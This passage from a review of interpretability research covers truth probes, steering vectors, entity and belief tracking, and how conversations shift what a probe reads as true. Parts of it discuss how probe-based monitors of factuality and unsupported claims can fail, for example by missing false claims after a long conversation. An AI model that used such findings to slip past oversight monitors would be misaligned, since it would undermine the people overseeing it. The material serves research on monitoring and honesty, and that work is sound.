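The size of the push therefore matters, and researchers often report it as a fraction of the activation's length. Besides comparing the result with pushes in random directions, they can push the opposite way, which should have the opposite effect if the direction represents what it is named for. To measure side effects, they compare the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text with and without the push, usually using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities don't change.

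Null results also need careful interpretation. Jayabahu steered the model along the truth direction from the ally-and-rival game and found no ordered effect at doses up to 8.6% of the typical activation's length. But the model told rivals the truth on 0% of trials without steering, so the test could detect only an increase in truth-telling, and the doses may have been too small to produce one.

### Inference-time intervention

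Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make models more truthful by steering them while they wrote. They used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. Each attention step consists of several heads working in parallel, and Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of every head in LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads were at chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They then edited the most accurate heads, 48 of them in the chosen setting, at every token of the answer:

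new head output = head output + α·σ·θ

Here θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α sets the strength. They compared several choices of θ, each at its own best α. The combined score in the table is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by declining to answer.

| Direction | True answers | Combined score | Multiple-choice accuracy | KL divergence on web text |
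|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random | 32.3% | 31.2% | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 34.7% | 33.4% | 26.2% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 36.3% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 45.1% | 42.3% | 28.8% | 0.27 |

The gains were larger in models with instruction training. Alpaca's combined score doubled, from 32.5% to 65.1%, and Vicuna's rose from 51.5% to 74.0%.

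The random control is weaker than it looks, because the random push barely disturbed the model on web text, while the difference of means disturbed it more than ten times as much. Pushes with the same α can differ in size because σ differs between directions. A random push with a KL divergence of 0.27 would have been a fairer comparison.

Stronger edits also made LLaMA answer "I have no comment" more often. Vicuna's true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the published scores imply that its informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Using the same small amount of labelled data, LLaMA got a combined score of 49.5% when it was shown example answers in the prompt, compared with 43.5% with the edit. The models improved much less when they only had to rank given answers than when they wrote their own. Alpaca's multiple-choice accuracy went from 27.8% to 31.9%. Refusals can't explain why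 its written answers improved more, because nearly all of them remained informative.

Without any retuning, the edit raised LLaMA's accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. So it also helped outside TruthfulQA, although Li and colleagues compared these scores only with the unedited model's.

### The best probe and the best push

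Li and colleagues' probe weights steered less well than their difference of means, as in Marks and Tegmark's interventions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this more strictly by comparing directions at a fixed side effect. They built a family of directions that runs from a probe to the difference of means:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ = 0 and Σ is invertible, w is the direction that best separates the classes relative to their spread. As λ grows, w corrects less for spread and approaches Δμ.

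A made-up two-dimensional example shows the trade-off. Let Δμ = (3, 1), and let the two coordinates be uncorrelated within each class, with variances of 9 and 1. Separation is the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class.

| λ | Direction | Separation | Share of a push that goes along Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | 1.41 | 0.60 |
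| 5 | (9, 7) | 1.22 | 0.94 |
| Very large | (3, 1) | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The best probe relies on the second coordinate because it is less noisy. But true and false statements differ mostly in the first coordinate, so much of a push along the probe's direction goes into the coordinate where they differ less.

Sadeghi and Becker found the same pattern in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, for both truthfulness and the sentiment of reviews. Probes worked best with λ near the average variance (which was 5 in the invented case), with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with λ at least ten times higher. At the same KL divergence on neutral sentences, the best truthfulness probe changed the model's preference for true answers over false ones only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best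 probe steered about as well as the difference of means.

Steering along the truthfulness probe's direction therefore affects the model, but only weakly. Li and colleagues' ranking of the two directions also holds in newer models, and the difference of means did not win only by disturbing the model more. However, the truthfulness directions came from TruthfulQA and were tested on held-out questions from the same benchmark, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well they would steer elsewhere.

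### Features inside a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which parts of a truth direction affect the output. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label statements incorrectly and tested Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction at layer 20. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Erasing it changed the model's "True" or "False" answer on 18.1% of statements.

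Tiwari and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" was to a small change in each feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed sets of 16 features and recorded how often the model's answer flipped and how far the probe's score moved.

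| How they chose the 16 features | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Output most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Contribute most to the probe's score, counting how active they are | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output more than removing the shared set did, but changed the model's output less. The size of the edit doesn't explain the smaller effect on the model, because removing the aligned set took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared set. The random control is less informative because 16 randomly chosen features are usually inactive, so removing them changes almost nothing.

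The paper's title is stronger than these results support, because much of what the probe reads in this model does influence the output. A feature's alignment with the probe's direction is a poor guide to its effect on the answer, partly because alignment ignores whether the feature is active. When activity is included, the features that contribute most to the probe's score are also the ones that most affect the answer, and removing just 16 of them has almost as much effect as erasing the whole direction.

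It is harder to tell whether that influence concerns truth. In one test on 800 statements, the model was instructed to lie and answered "True" to 710. Removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. These figures imply that at least 70 of the 86 statements were true, as one would expect if the model had been using the removed features to identify true statements. But the instruction to lie already pushes answers to true statements towards "False", so a change that pushed all answers equally towards "False" might flip mostly the same ones.

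### Changing a refusal and changing a fact

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared two directions in Qwen3-1.7B. One separates questions the model will refuse from those it will get wrong, and the other separates questions it will answer correctly from the rest. The 784 test questions included some about obscure facts and some about events after the model's training data ends. The model answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong.

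Kazei steered the model only at the last token of the prompt. On 30 questions that the model had got wrong, a push of 0.9 times the activation's length towards refusal raised the share of answers opening with a refusal phrase, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", from 10% to 97%. But only 30% of the answers became full refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer the question. The opposite push, at 1.2 times the activation's length, turned 77% of 30 refusals into wrong answers. Random pushes had little effect when they were shorter than the activation, but at greater lengths one of them also disrupted some refusals.

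Forcing the opening words of a refusal, without editing the activations, produced full refusals as often as pushing the activations along the direction did. The direction therefore seems to control how the answer begins, and the model produces the rest by ordinary text prediction.

The correctness direction had no comparable effect. Pushing either way along it had much the same result, which suggests that any change came from the size of the push. The few answers that changed were mostly borderline.

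Sadeghi and Becker found a similar contrast in their larger models, using a direction for questions the model couldn't answer. Steering towards "unknown" raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied from sample to sample, compared with 1 to 9 points for a push in a random direction. But when at least one of the model's sampled answers was correct, the push corrected the main answer in only 3% to 11% of cases, about as often as a random push did.

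Kazei's explanation for the difference is that a model can always open with a refusal, but needs a particular fact to answer correctly. A single direction, added in the same way to every question, can't supply the name of every Oscar winner. At most it can shift the model between answers it might already have given. A truth direction might have an effect only once there is a claim to assess, and at the end of the prompt the model hasn't made one yet.

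Qwen was also an unpromising model for this test, because its correctness probe beat the best predictor based on the question's text and category by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. A failure to steer Llama 3.2 3B would be more informative, because its correctness probe beat such predictors by 24.9 points on PopQA, a set of trivia questions.

### Steering towards the likelier answer

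Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that these directions don't represent concepts such as correctness. They propose that probes and steering vectors instead follow how much probability the model assigns to each competing answer. Many different texts can give the same answer, for example "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so an answer's probability is the total over all of those texts. They call the set of texts the answer's basin and the total probability its mass.

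To separate probability from correctness, they trained probes on two sets of multiple-choice questions, both labeled for correctness. The correct answer was more probable than the wrong one in the first set and less probable in the second. They then compared the probes on new questions with a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. In all 12 combinations of four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 base models with three datasets, probes trained on the first set chose correct answers more often than the baseline, and probes trained on the second set chose them less often.

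Yu and colleagues trained another probe only on pairs of wrong answers, to give the more probable one a higher score. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe still picked the correct answer to 78.0% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 50.0% for the baseline.

They found the same reversal when steering Gemma-3-4B. A vector pointing from wrong answers to correct ones favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong. It would be useful to know whether other steering vectors do the same, because any edit that makes a model more confident in general will favour the more probable answer.

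The probing results are weaker evidence against truth probes than they appear. On an ordinary exam question, the model's most probable answer is usually its best estimate. Training a probe only on questions where the correct answer is less probable therefore trains it to rank answers higher when the model believes them less. Even a probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would reverse under this training. To tell whether a probe reads belief or answer probability, researchers need prompts on which the two differ, such as instructions to lie. In Jayabahu's game, Gemma-2-9B always gave rivals the false answer, yet a probe fitted on both roles still ranked the true answer higher. Such a probe therefore can't be reading only answer probability, although the game's prompt stated the true answer.

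The hypothesis also suggests another explanation for Li and colleagues' gains. LLaMA-7B ranked the true answer first on only 26% of TruthfulQA questions, so a direction from false to true answers there would often run from more probable answers to less probable ones. Pushing the model along this direction should raise accuracy on TruthfulQA and lower it where the correct answer is already the most probable. But accuracy rose slightly on TriviaQA, where the correct answer already came first about 90% of the time. This is evidence against the explanation, though the rise is too small to be conclusive.

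### What the failures count against

Steering tends to work when the model is given a claim to judge. Marks and Tegmark reversed the labels on finished statements, and Sadeghi and Becker changed preferences between answers that they supplied. Steering tends to fail when the model has to come up with a fact itself. These failures are evidence against a truth direction giving access to hidden knowledge, but a model can use a feature to judge claims even if it can't retrieve answers through it. Ying and colleagues found near-zero effects when steering Llama-8B, which is harder to explain this way because they also measured preferences between supplied answers.

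Another reply is that the edits were too narrow. Kazei changed one token at one layer, whereas Li and colleagues changed 48 heads at every token. They also found that a second probe, perpendicular to the first, still did better than chance. After Bürger and colleagues erased two truth directions, true and false statements about cities could still be separated. If later layers can draw on any of several copies, erasing one may have no effect, as under the second rule in the invented model. Even refusal has no unique direction. Kazei found three directions, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, that all made the model begin its reply with a refusal.

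This reply is plausible, so none of these null results shows that a model lacks a truth feature or never uses one. They are evidence only against particular directions at particular places in the model. But the reply also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a researcher can always add another direction or layer. Enough edits can also make a model output almost anything, whether or not it represents truth.

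A fair test would choose the directions, layers and tokens using one subject, then apply them unchanged to another. As a control, it would also erase an equal number of random directions that have the same side effect on neutral text. If the model uses the truth directions, erasing them should make it worse at judging whether Paris is in France, but it should still be able to tell that the sentence is about a city.

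## What a model keeps track of in the text it reads

A model can judge "Paris is in France" from what it learned in training, but much of what matters in a conversation appears only in the text. Suppose a model reads that a company has moved its head office from Paris to Lyon, and that Anna, who works there, is on leave and hasn't heard. If the model keeps track of the situation, it will answer "Lyon" when asked where the office is, and if it also keeps track of beliefs, it will answer "Paris" when asked where Anna thinks it is. If it distinguishes what the text supports from what it learned in training, it will answer "Lyon" even if every training document puts the office in Paris, and it will recognise that the text gives no reason for the move.

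A model could have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a model that did not track who knows what could still give the office's location.

### Binding attributes to entities

Even when nothing changes, a model has to keep straight which attribute belongs to which thing. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B short passages saying, for instance, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Training can't have taught the model where this Alice lives, so the link has to be in the activations. They proposed that the model adds a label, which they call a binding ID, to both members of a pair:

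activation over the k-th country = vector for that country + binding vector k

The names get binding vectors of their own. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two countries' labels by averaging over many passages. They added it to the activations over "France" and subtracted it from those over "Thailand", which should pair Alice with Thailand. Accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 0.99 to at most 0.03. Switching the labels on the names had the same effect. Switching both brought accuracy back to at least 0.97, so the edits hadn't simply damaged the model. Edits with random vectors had almost no effect.

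A later paper, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that the order in which things appear is a reliable cue only near the beginning and end of a text. In the middle, models depend on two other retrieval mechanisms that give sharper signals.

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether one token can carry the attributes of two characters. They gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight character descriptions, each implying a trait such as "brave" or "patient", and trained probes on the activations over the full stops. The probes could decode a character's trait almost perfectly over that character's own description. They could also decode it over the next character's description, but along largely different directions. When Bob's description follows Alice's, the activations over it therefore encode Bob's trait in a "current-entity slot"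 and Alice's in a "prior-entity slot".

A model can use a decodable feature to answer some questions and not others, as Bogdan and Lindsey found with the prior-entity slot. They copied activations from a list with a tall Alice into one with no tall character. Copying the activations from Alice's sentence made the model more likely to say that someone in the list was tall. Copying those from Bob's sentence had virtually no effect on that question, even though Alice's trait is decodable there, but it did matter when the question was who came after Alice. Steering along the prior-entity directions also changed how readily the model reported that two neighbours had opposite traits.

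Bogdan and Lindsey also tried sentences that seem to force two pairings onto one word: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance at saying who prepares or consumes what, and much larger open-weight models made regular mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly answered correctly even with the original wording. An overloaded "food" token is a plausible explanation for the errors, but the models that succeed are closed, so outside researchers can't check how they avoid them.

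### Boxes and their contents

The box task, which Kim and Schuster introduced in 2023, also requires a model to track changes. A typical text might say that a coin is in Box 0, a lamp in Box 1 and a rope in Box 2, then continue, "Put the map into Box 1. Move the coin from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the". The model should complete the last sentence with the lamp, the map and the coin.

A model could answer a question about Box 1 by updating a full record of every box as it reads, or by waiting for the question and then collecting the relevant information. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, trained three kinds of linear probe to test which it does. Every probe took the activation at the last word, "the", as input, and each kind had 100 probes, one per possible object.

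| Probe | What it predicts | Accuracy in CodeLlama-13B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Which of the seven boxes holds the object, if any | Below 0.3 | About 0.12 |
| Local | Whether the object is in the box in the question | Near 0.9 | About 0.5 |
| Mention | Whether the text mentions the object | High | |

The global and local figures count only objects that appear in the text. Most of the 100 objects are absent from any given text, so if all of them counted, a probe could score well by always predicting "not present". Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) note in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* that an influential earlier probing result rested mostly on such trivial cases.

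The low global score suggests that the model keeps no full record, at least in a linear form at that token. Although the model needs only Box 1 by then, Tang and colleagues got worse results at an earlier token, the full stop before the question. They also couldn't decode the updated contents of the relevant boxes from the sentences that changed them.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant sentences in parallel once the question is clear. If it worked through the changes to Box 1 one at a time, layer by layer, probes for the box's earlier contents should do best in earlier layers than probes for its final contents, but they didn't.

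This shortcut can cause mistakes when the text removes something. Probes could detect a "removed" tag over both the object's name and the box number, but only erasing the one over the object's name brought the object back into the model's answer. The model seems to mark the jar as gone everywhere, rather than just from Box 2. The mistake never shows in the original task because every object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations where the mistake should show.

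| Situation | Object wrongly left out, CodeLlama-13B | Object wrongly left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Failures fixed by erasing the tag, 13B | Failures fixed by erasing the tag, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

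The study predicted mistakes that nobody had looked for, which is unusual for a study of activations and is better evidence for the mechanism than the probe scores. The success rates for the fix are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best. The 50% in the last row is based on only about three failures.

### Old values in a dialogue

Attention only brings information forward, so the activations over a sentence don't change after the model has read past it. If a user asks for a cheap hotel and later says "expensive", the activations over "cheap" stay the same.

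Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied eight chat models on dialogues of this kind, in which users look for places such as hotels and restaurants. Probes applied to the words where the user stated a detail identified it with 96% to 99% accuracy. Three turns later, just before the model acted, accuracy was 18% to 31%. When Dokme and Heck added the detail's name at that point, without its value, accuracy rose to between 62% and 94%. This fits the box results, because the value becomes readable once the text makes clear that the model needs it.

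After a user changed a detail, probes could still read both the old and new values at the places where they were mentioned. But when the model had to act, probes did little better than guessing at identifying which value applied (51% to 59% on matched pairs of dialogues, where guessing gives 50%). Some models did better than the probes. Llama-70B chose the valid value in both dialogues of a pair 72% of the time, compared with 3% for Qwen-7B, so Llama used information that the probes didn't find.

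The old value also still affects the output after the user replaces it. Dokme and Heck blocked later tokens from attending to its mention, which lowered the model's preference for that value by an average of 14.7 log-probability units while it was still valid and 6.3 after it had been replaced. Some drop is inevitable when the only mention of a value is blocked, but the comparison shows that a correction weakens the old value's influence without removing it.

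Models can still be good at following a story. Drożdż and Heilbron asked 48 people and a range of models where an object ends up in short, natural-sounding narratives. People were right 75% of the time when they answered freely and 79% when they chose between options. Models reached the human level at 410 million parameters, and two models of about 70 billion were close to perfect. The comparison probably favors the models, since people had 40 seconds to read and a model can attend to every earlier word. The question is also easier to answer by retrieval than the one in the box task, because the last sentence that describes moving an object is often enough to tell where it ended up.

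### Who believes what

In the classic test of belief tracking, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. A child is asked where Sally will look for it. A child who keeps track of what Sally believes says the basket.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used simpler stories to work out the steps Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses to track characters' beliefs. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model must then say what Carla believes the cup contains.

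The basic operation is called a lookback. The model copies one piece of information both to the token that holds some content and to a later token where that content may be needed. When the later copy matches the earlier one, attention fetches the content stored with the earlier copy. Answering the question takes two lookbacks.

| Layers | What the activations hold |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | Over the names and objects, their order: Bob and the bottle came first, Carla and the cup second |
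| 33–38 | Over "coffee", copies of Carla's and the cup's order, and a note that this is the second drink |
| By 34 | At the end of the question, copies of Carla's and the cup's order |
| 34–52 | At the end of the question, "second drink", which the first lookback fetched by matching those copies |
| 52–56 | The second lookback uses "second drink" to fetch the word "coffee" |

The best evidence for the intermediate step comes from patching. Prakash and colleagues gave the model a second story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the right answer was the first drink, tea. They then copied the activation at the end of this question into the original run. When they did this after layer 56, the model's answer became "tea", as expected if the activation already held the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer". Beer is the first drink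 in the original story but not the answer to either question, so the activation must have carried "first drink" rather than the name of a drink.

Another lookback tracks who can see whom. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the activations over that sentence encode the relation in layers 10 to 23. The question's tokens look back to it between layers 24 and 31, and the model's answer about what Bob believes is in the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The tokens seem to retrieve Carla's place in the order of characters, but Prakash and colleagues couldn't be sure because there were only two.

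Each of these experiments used 80 stories that the model answered correctly, so they describe how it succeeds and not how often. The stories are also a limited test of belief. What Carla believes about her cup is true, and a character who missed something simply doesn't know. To answer that Carla believes the cup holds coffee, the model needs only the kind of binding that connects Alice to France. (Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears on BigToM, another set of stories about beliefs.)

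### One slot for belief and reality

In the Sally story, a model must keep two answers apart. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used the shortest texts that require this, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for a small subspace of the activations where swapping in the contents from another text changes the model's answer to the colour given in that other text.

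In Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, the subspace that controlled answers about Anna's belief also shifted answers about reality, 87% to 95% as far as it could shift answers about her belief. It should have had little effect on answers about reality if the models stored beliefs and facts separately. Steele and colleagues call this subspace a value slot, which holds a colour but doesn't mark whether the colour is believed or real.

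The distinction between belief and reality appears at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues found another subspace there, which they call a router. When they replaced its contents with those from a text describing someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, the answer switched from red to blue every time, never to the colour in the other text. So the copied contents made the model answer with the belief but did not carry a colour. A separate router selects reality, and the two routers' functions overlap little.

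To check that the model normally uses the routers, Steele and colleagues erased the belief router from OLMo-2-7B during an ordinary run. Accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to 0%. Erasing the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Erasing random subspaces of the same size changed almost nothing.

The value slot can hold a belief that the text states or one that the model has to infer, for example when Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but missed the repainting. Changing whom a character saw flipped about 99% of the inferred beliefs but hardly any of the stated ones. In the base models, though, a subspace trained on either kind of belief also controlled most beliefs of the other kind. Steele and colleagues suggest that lookbacks like those Prakash and colleagues described fill the slot when the text doesn't state the belief.

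In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the belief clause or the reality clause. But the part of the activation that determines the answer doesn't contain that information, so the probe result alone would have been misleading.

All the texts came from a few templates, nearly all about colours, and the models had 7 or 14 billion parameters. One control failed in the Qwen models, apparently because the copied contexts produced slightly unnatural activations. "Reality" in these texts means whatever the text describes as real. No model could have learned the colour of Anna's cup in training, so the reality router may be unrelated to the directions that separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain".

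### Text against memory

The two kinds of truth differ when a text contradicts what the model learned, which researchers call a context-memory conflict. To create one, researchers must know the model's stored answer. *Task Matters* (2025) counts an answer as stored only if the model gives it under every wording of the question and rejects the alternatives. Some facts fail this test because the training data contain conflicting claims about them or because they change over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) measures this instability by semantic entropy, which is high when a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning.

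Studies disagree about whether models follow the text or their memory when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compiles some of the results. In a 2021 study that swapped names in a passage, models gave the memorised answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 study that used fluent passages arguing for a different answer, they followed the text 96% of the time. In a 2022 study that gave models 50 to 100 passages, they answered from memory in less than 3.6% of cases. *Three Regimes* attributes the differences to the quality and amount of the evidence. That is plausible, since a passage with one name replaced often reads oddly, but models also changed rapidly over the three years these studies span, which may explain some of the difference.

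A model can answer wrongly by following the text in its prompt. On questions that called for stored knowledge, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

Researchers have found some attention heads that promote the answer given in the text and others that promote the answer the model memorised. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites later work finding that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. The label "context head" therefore describes what a head did on one set of prompts, and editing that head does not reliably make a model follow the text.

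### Statements the text doesn't support

A model can also add things that the text never mentioned. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe trained to detect such statements. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote summary sentences for news articles, some faithful and some with an invented detail. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote endings for short stories, some of which contradicted the story, for example by having a bald man get a haircut. Google's Gemma-2 then read each text with its added sentence. The probe was a logistic regression on Gemma's activation at the final full stop.

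An F1 score combines the share of flagged sentences that are unsupported with the share of unsupported sentences that the probe flags. The probe scored 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news articles. On the stories, it scored 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter version.

The news scores probably overstate what the probe can do. GPT-4.1 received different instructions for the two kinds of sentence, so a probe could learn to recognize the style of its inventions, a risk O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly perfect transfer from one news set to the other doesn't rule this out, because the same prompts produced the sentences in both. Invented details about real events are also usually false, not just unsupported, so detecting implausibility alone would improve a probe's score. The stories are a better test because their characters don't exist outside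 the text. But the score of 0.75 on the stories is only modestly better than the F1 of 0.67 that flagging every ending would give if half the endings are contradictions.

Steering raises another doubt about what the direction represents. O'Neill and colleagues trained a probe on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and added the probe's direction to the model's activations as it began to summarise articles. A strong push one way raised the share of summaries with unsupported claims to 86%. An equal push the other way lowered it to 35%, but 84% of those summaries repeated themselves. On a million samples of unrelated text, the probe also gave its lowest scores to repetitive passages. The direction may partly track whether text is new or repeated. That would help a detector of unsupported claims, since a sentence that repeats the article can't add anything to it.

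Gemma wrote the sentences in the steering experiment, but other models wrote the ones in the detection tests. Gemma's activations depend only on the text it reads, so the probe would give an invented detail the same score whether GPT-4.1 made it up on request, added it by mistake or copied it from a person. The score therefore can't distinguish a lie from an error, or show what happened inside the model that wrote the sentence, including whether its activations marked the detail as unsupported.

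This independence is useful for monitoring because a company can check text from a model whose activations it can't see. To learn about the writer, researchers would need to probe its activations as it produced the sentence, then compare the result with an observer's score for the same words. They would also need unsupported sentences that nobody had asked for, because a probe on GPT-4.1 could just be detecting the instruction to invent something, which Gemma never saw.

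## How a conversation changes what a probe reads as true

Most of the probes described so far scored a statement alone or after a short prompt, but a chat model often answers after many earlier messages, including its own. If an assistant has spent several turns praising the healing power of chakras, the energy centres of some Indian spiritual traditions, a truth probe fitted before the conversation may no longer rank correct answers about chakras above wrong ones. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) described truth directions as context sensitive, and later work has tracked them through whole conversations.

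### From opposite day to chakras

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They assembled yes/no questions, half of which had "Yes" as the correct answer. They gave Gemma each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its reply and once with "No", and recorded the activation at that word. They then trained a logistic regression on these activations to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Because the reply is supplied, this probe can score answers that Gemma would not have given.

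They built their first probe using only questions with nothing before them. They then told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. After that, the probe scored wrong answers to new questions higher than right ones. A direction separating ethical from unethical answers reversed in the same way.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, the ambiguity that Jayabahu's game was designed to expose. So they refitted it on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, using the true answers as labels throughout. Gemma answered 99.0% of the general questions correctly with an empty prompt and 11.8% with the opposite-day prompt, so a probe that followed Gemma's answers could not have fitted both halves of the data.

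They summarise the probe's scores on a set of questions by a margin:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer)

Here are invented scores for one question, "Can balancing your chakras cure an infection?", to which the correct answer is "No".

| When | Score of "No" | Score of "Yes" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 2 | −1 | +3 |
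| After it | −1 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| After it, with both scores 3 lower | −4 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

A negative margin means that the probe scores the wrong answer above the right one. The last row shows that the margin does not change when a shift affects both answers equally. In that row the wrong answer still scores higher, but the probe classifies both answers as nonfactual.

Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, published by earlier researchers, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma's accuracy changed as follows.

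| Questions | Empty prompt | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemma's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

The probe's margins changed in the same pattern, turning negative for questions about each conversation's topic and staying roughly the same for general facts. A monitor that stopped the chakras conversation whenever an answer scored as nonfactual would therefore have let the false claims through by the end. Sparse autoencoders carry a similar risk, because researchers name each direction once and assume the name fits throughout a text.

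But Gemma was also less accurate on the topic questions than on the general ones to begin with, so its answers to them may have been easier to shift whatever the conversation was about. Asking the chakra questions after the consciousness conversation would be a useful control.

### What makes the scores flip

The margin changed in much the same way whether Gemma was given a replayed script of the consciousness conversation or wrote its own replies. When Gemma wrote its own replies, Lampinen and colleagues kept the user's messages as close to the original as they could.

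The assistant's position in the conversation matters more. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

Stories had much less effect than the conversations. In these tests, a user asked for a science-fiction story and the scripted reply supplied one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved the margin on related questions. A story about a language model, also called Gemma, that becomes conscious moved it somewhat more.

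The change is also partly reversible. Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user says the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. The margin on the chakra questions then moved part of the way back towards the correct answers. Unexpectedly, the margin on general facts shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

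The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues could test Qwen3 14B only on opposite day, where its scores also reversed. On the consciousness questions, its accuracy was only 52.2% even with an empty prompt, so they had no reliable baseline for measuring a change.

A conversation could also reverse the effect of steering. They fitted a different direction, at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the answer should be "Yes". With an empty prompt, steering along this direction made Gemma say "Yes" more often. It still did so after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made Gemma say "No" more often. Steering that works in testing can therefore have the opposite effect later in a conversation. The result doesn't show whether Gemma uses the factuality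 direction, which they had measured at a different token.

### A persona's beliefs that still score as false

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller changes. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters, ten historical figures such as Darwin and five general types from a period. For each character, they compared false claims the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light waves, with false claims on matched topics that the character would have rejected. If the role changes what the model represents as true, only the claims the character would have believed should move towards "true".

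They set up the characters with a detailed system prompt, by preceding the test with up to 32 first-person questions and answers about the character's life that didn't name the character, or by fine-tuning models on 300 in-character answers. They trained their probe on plain true and false statements and scaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

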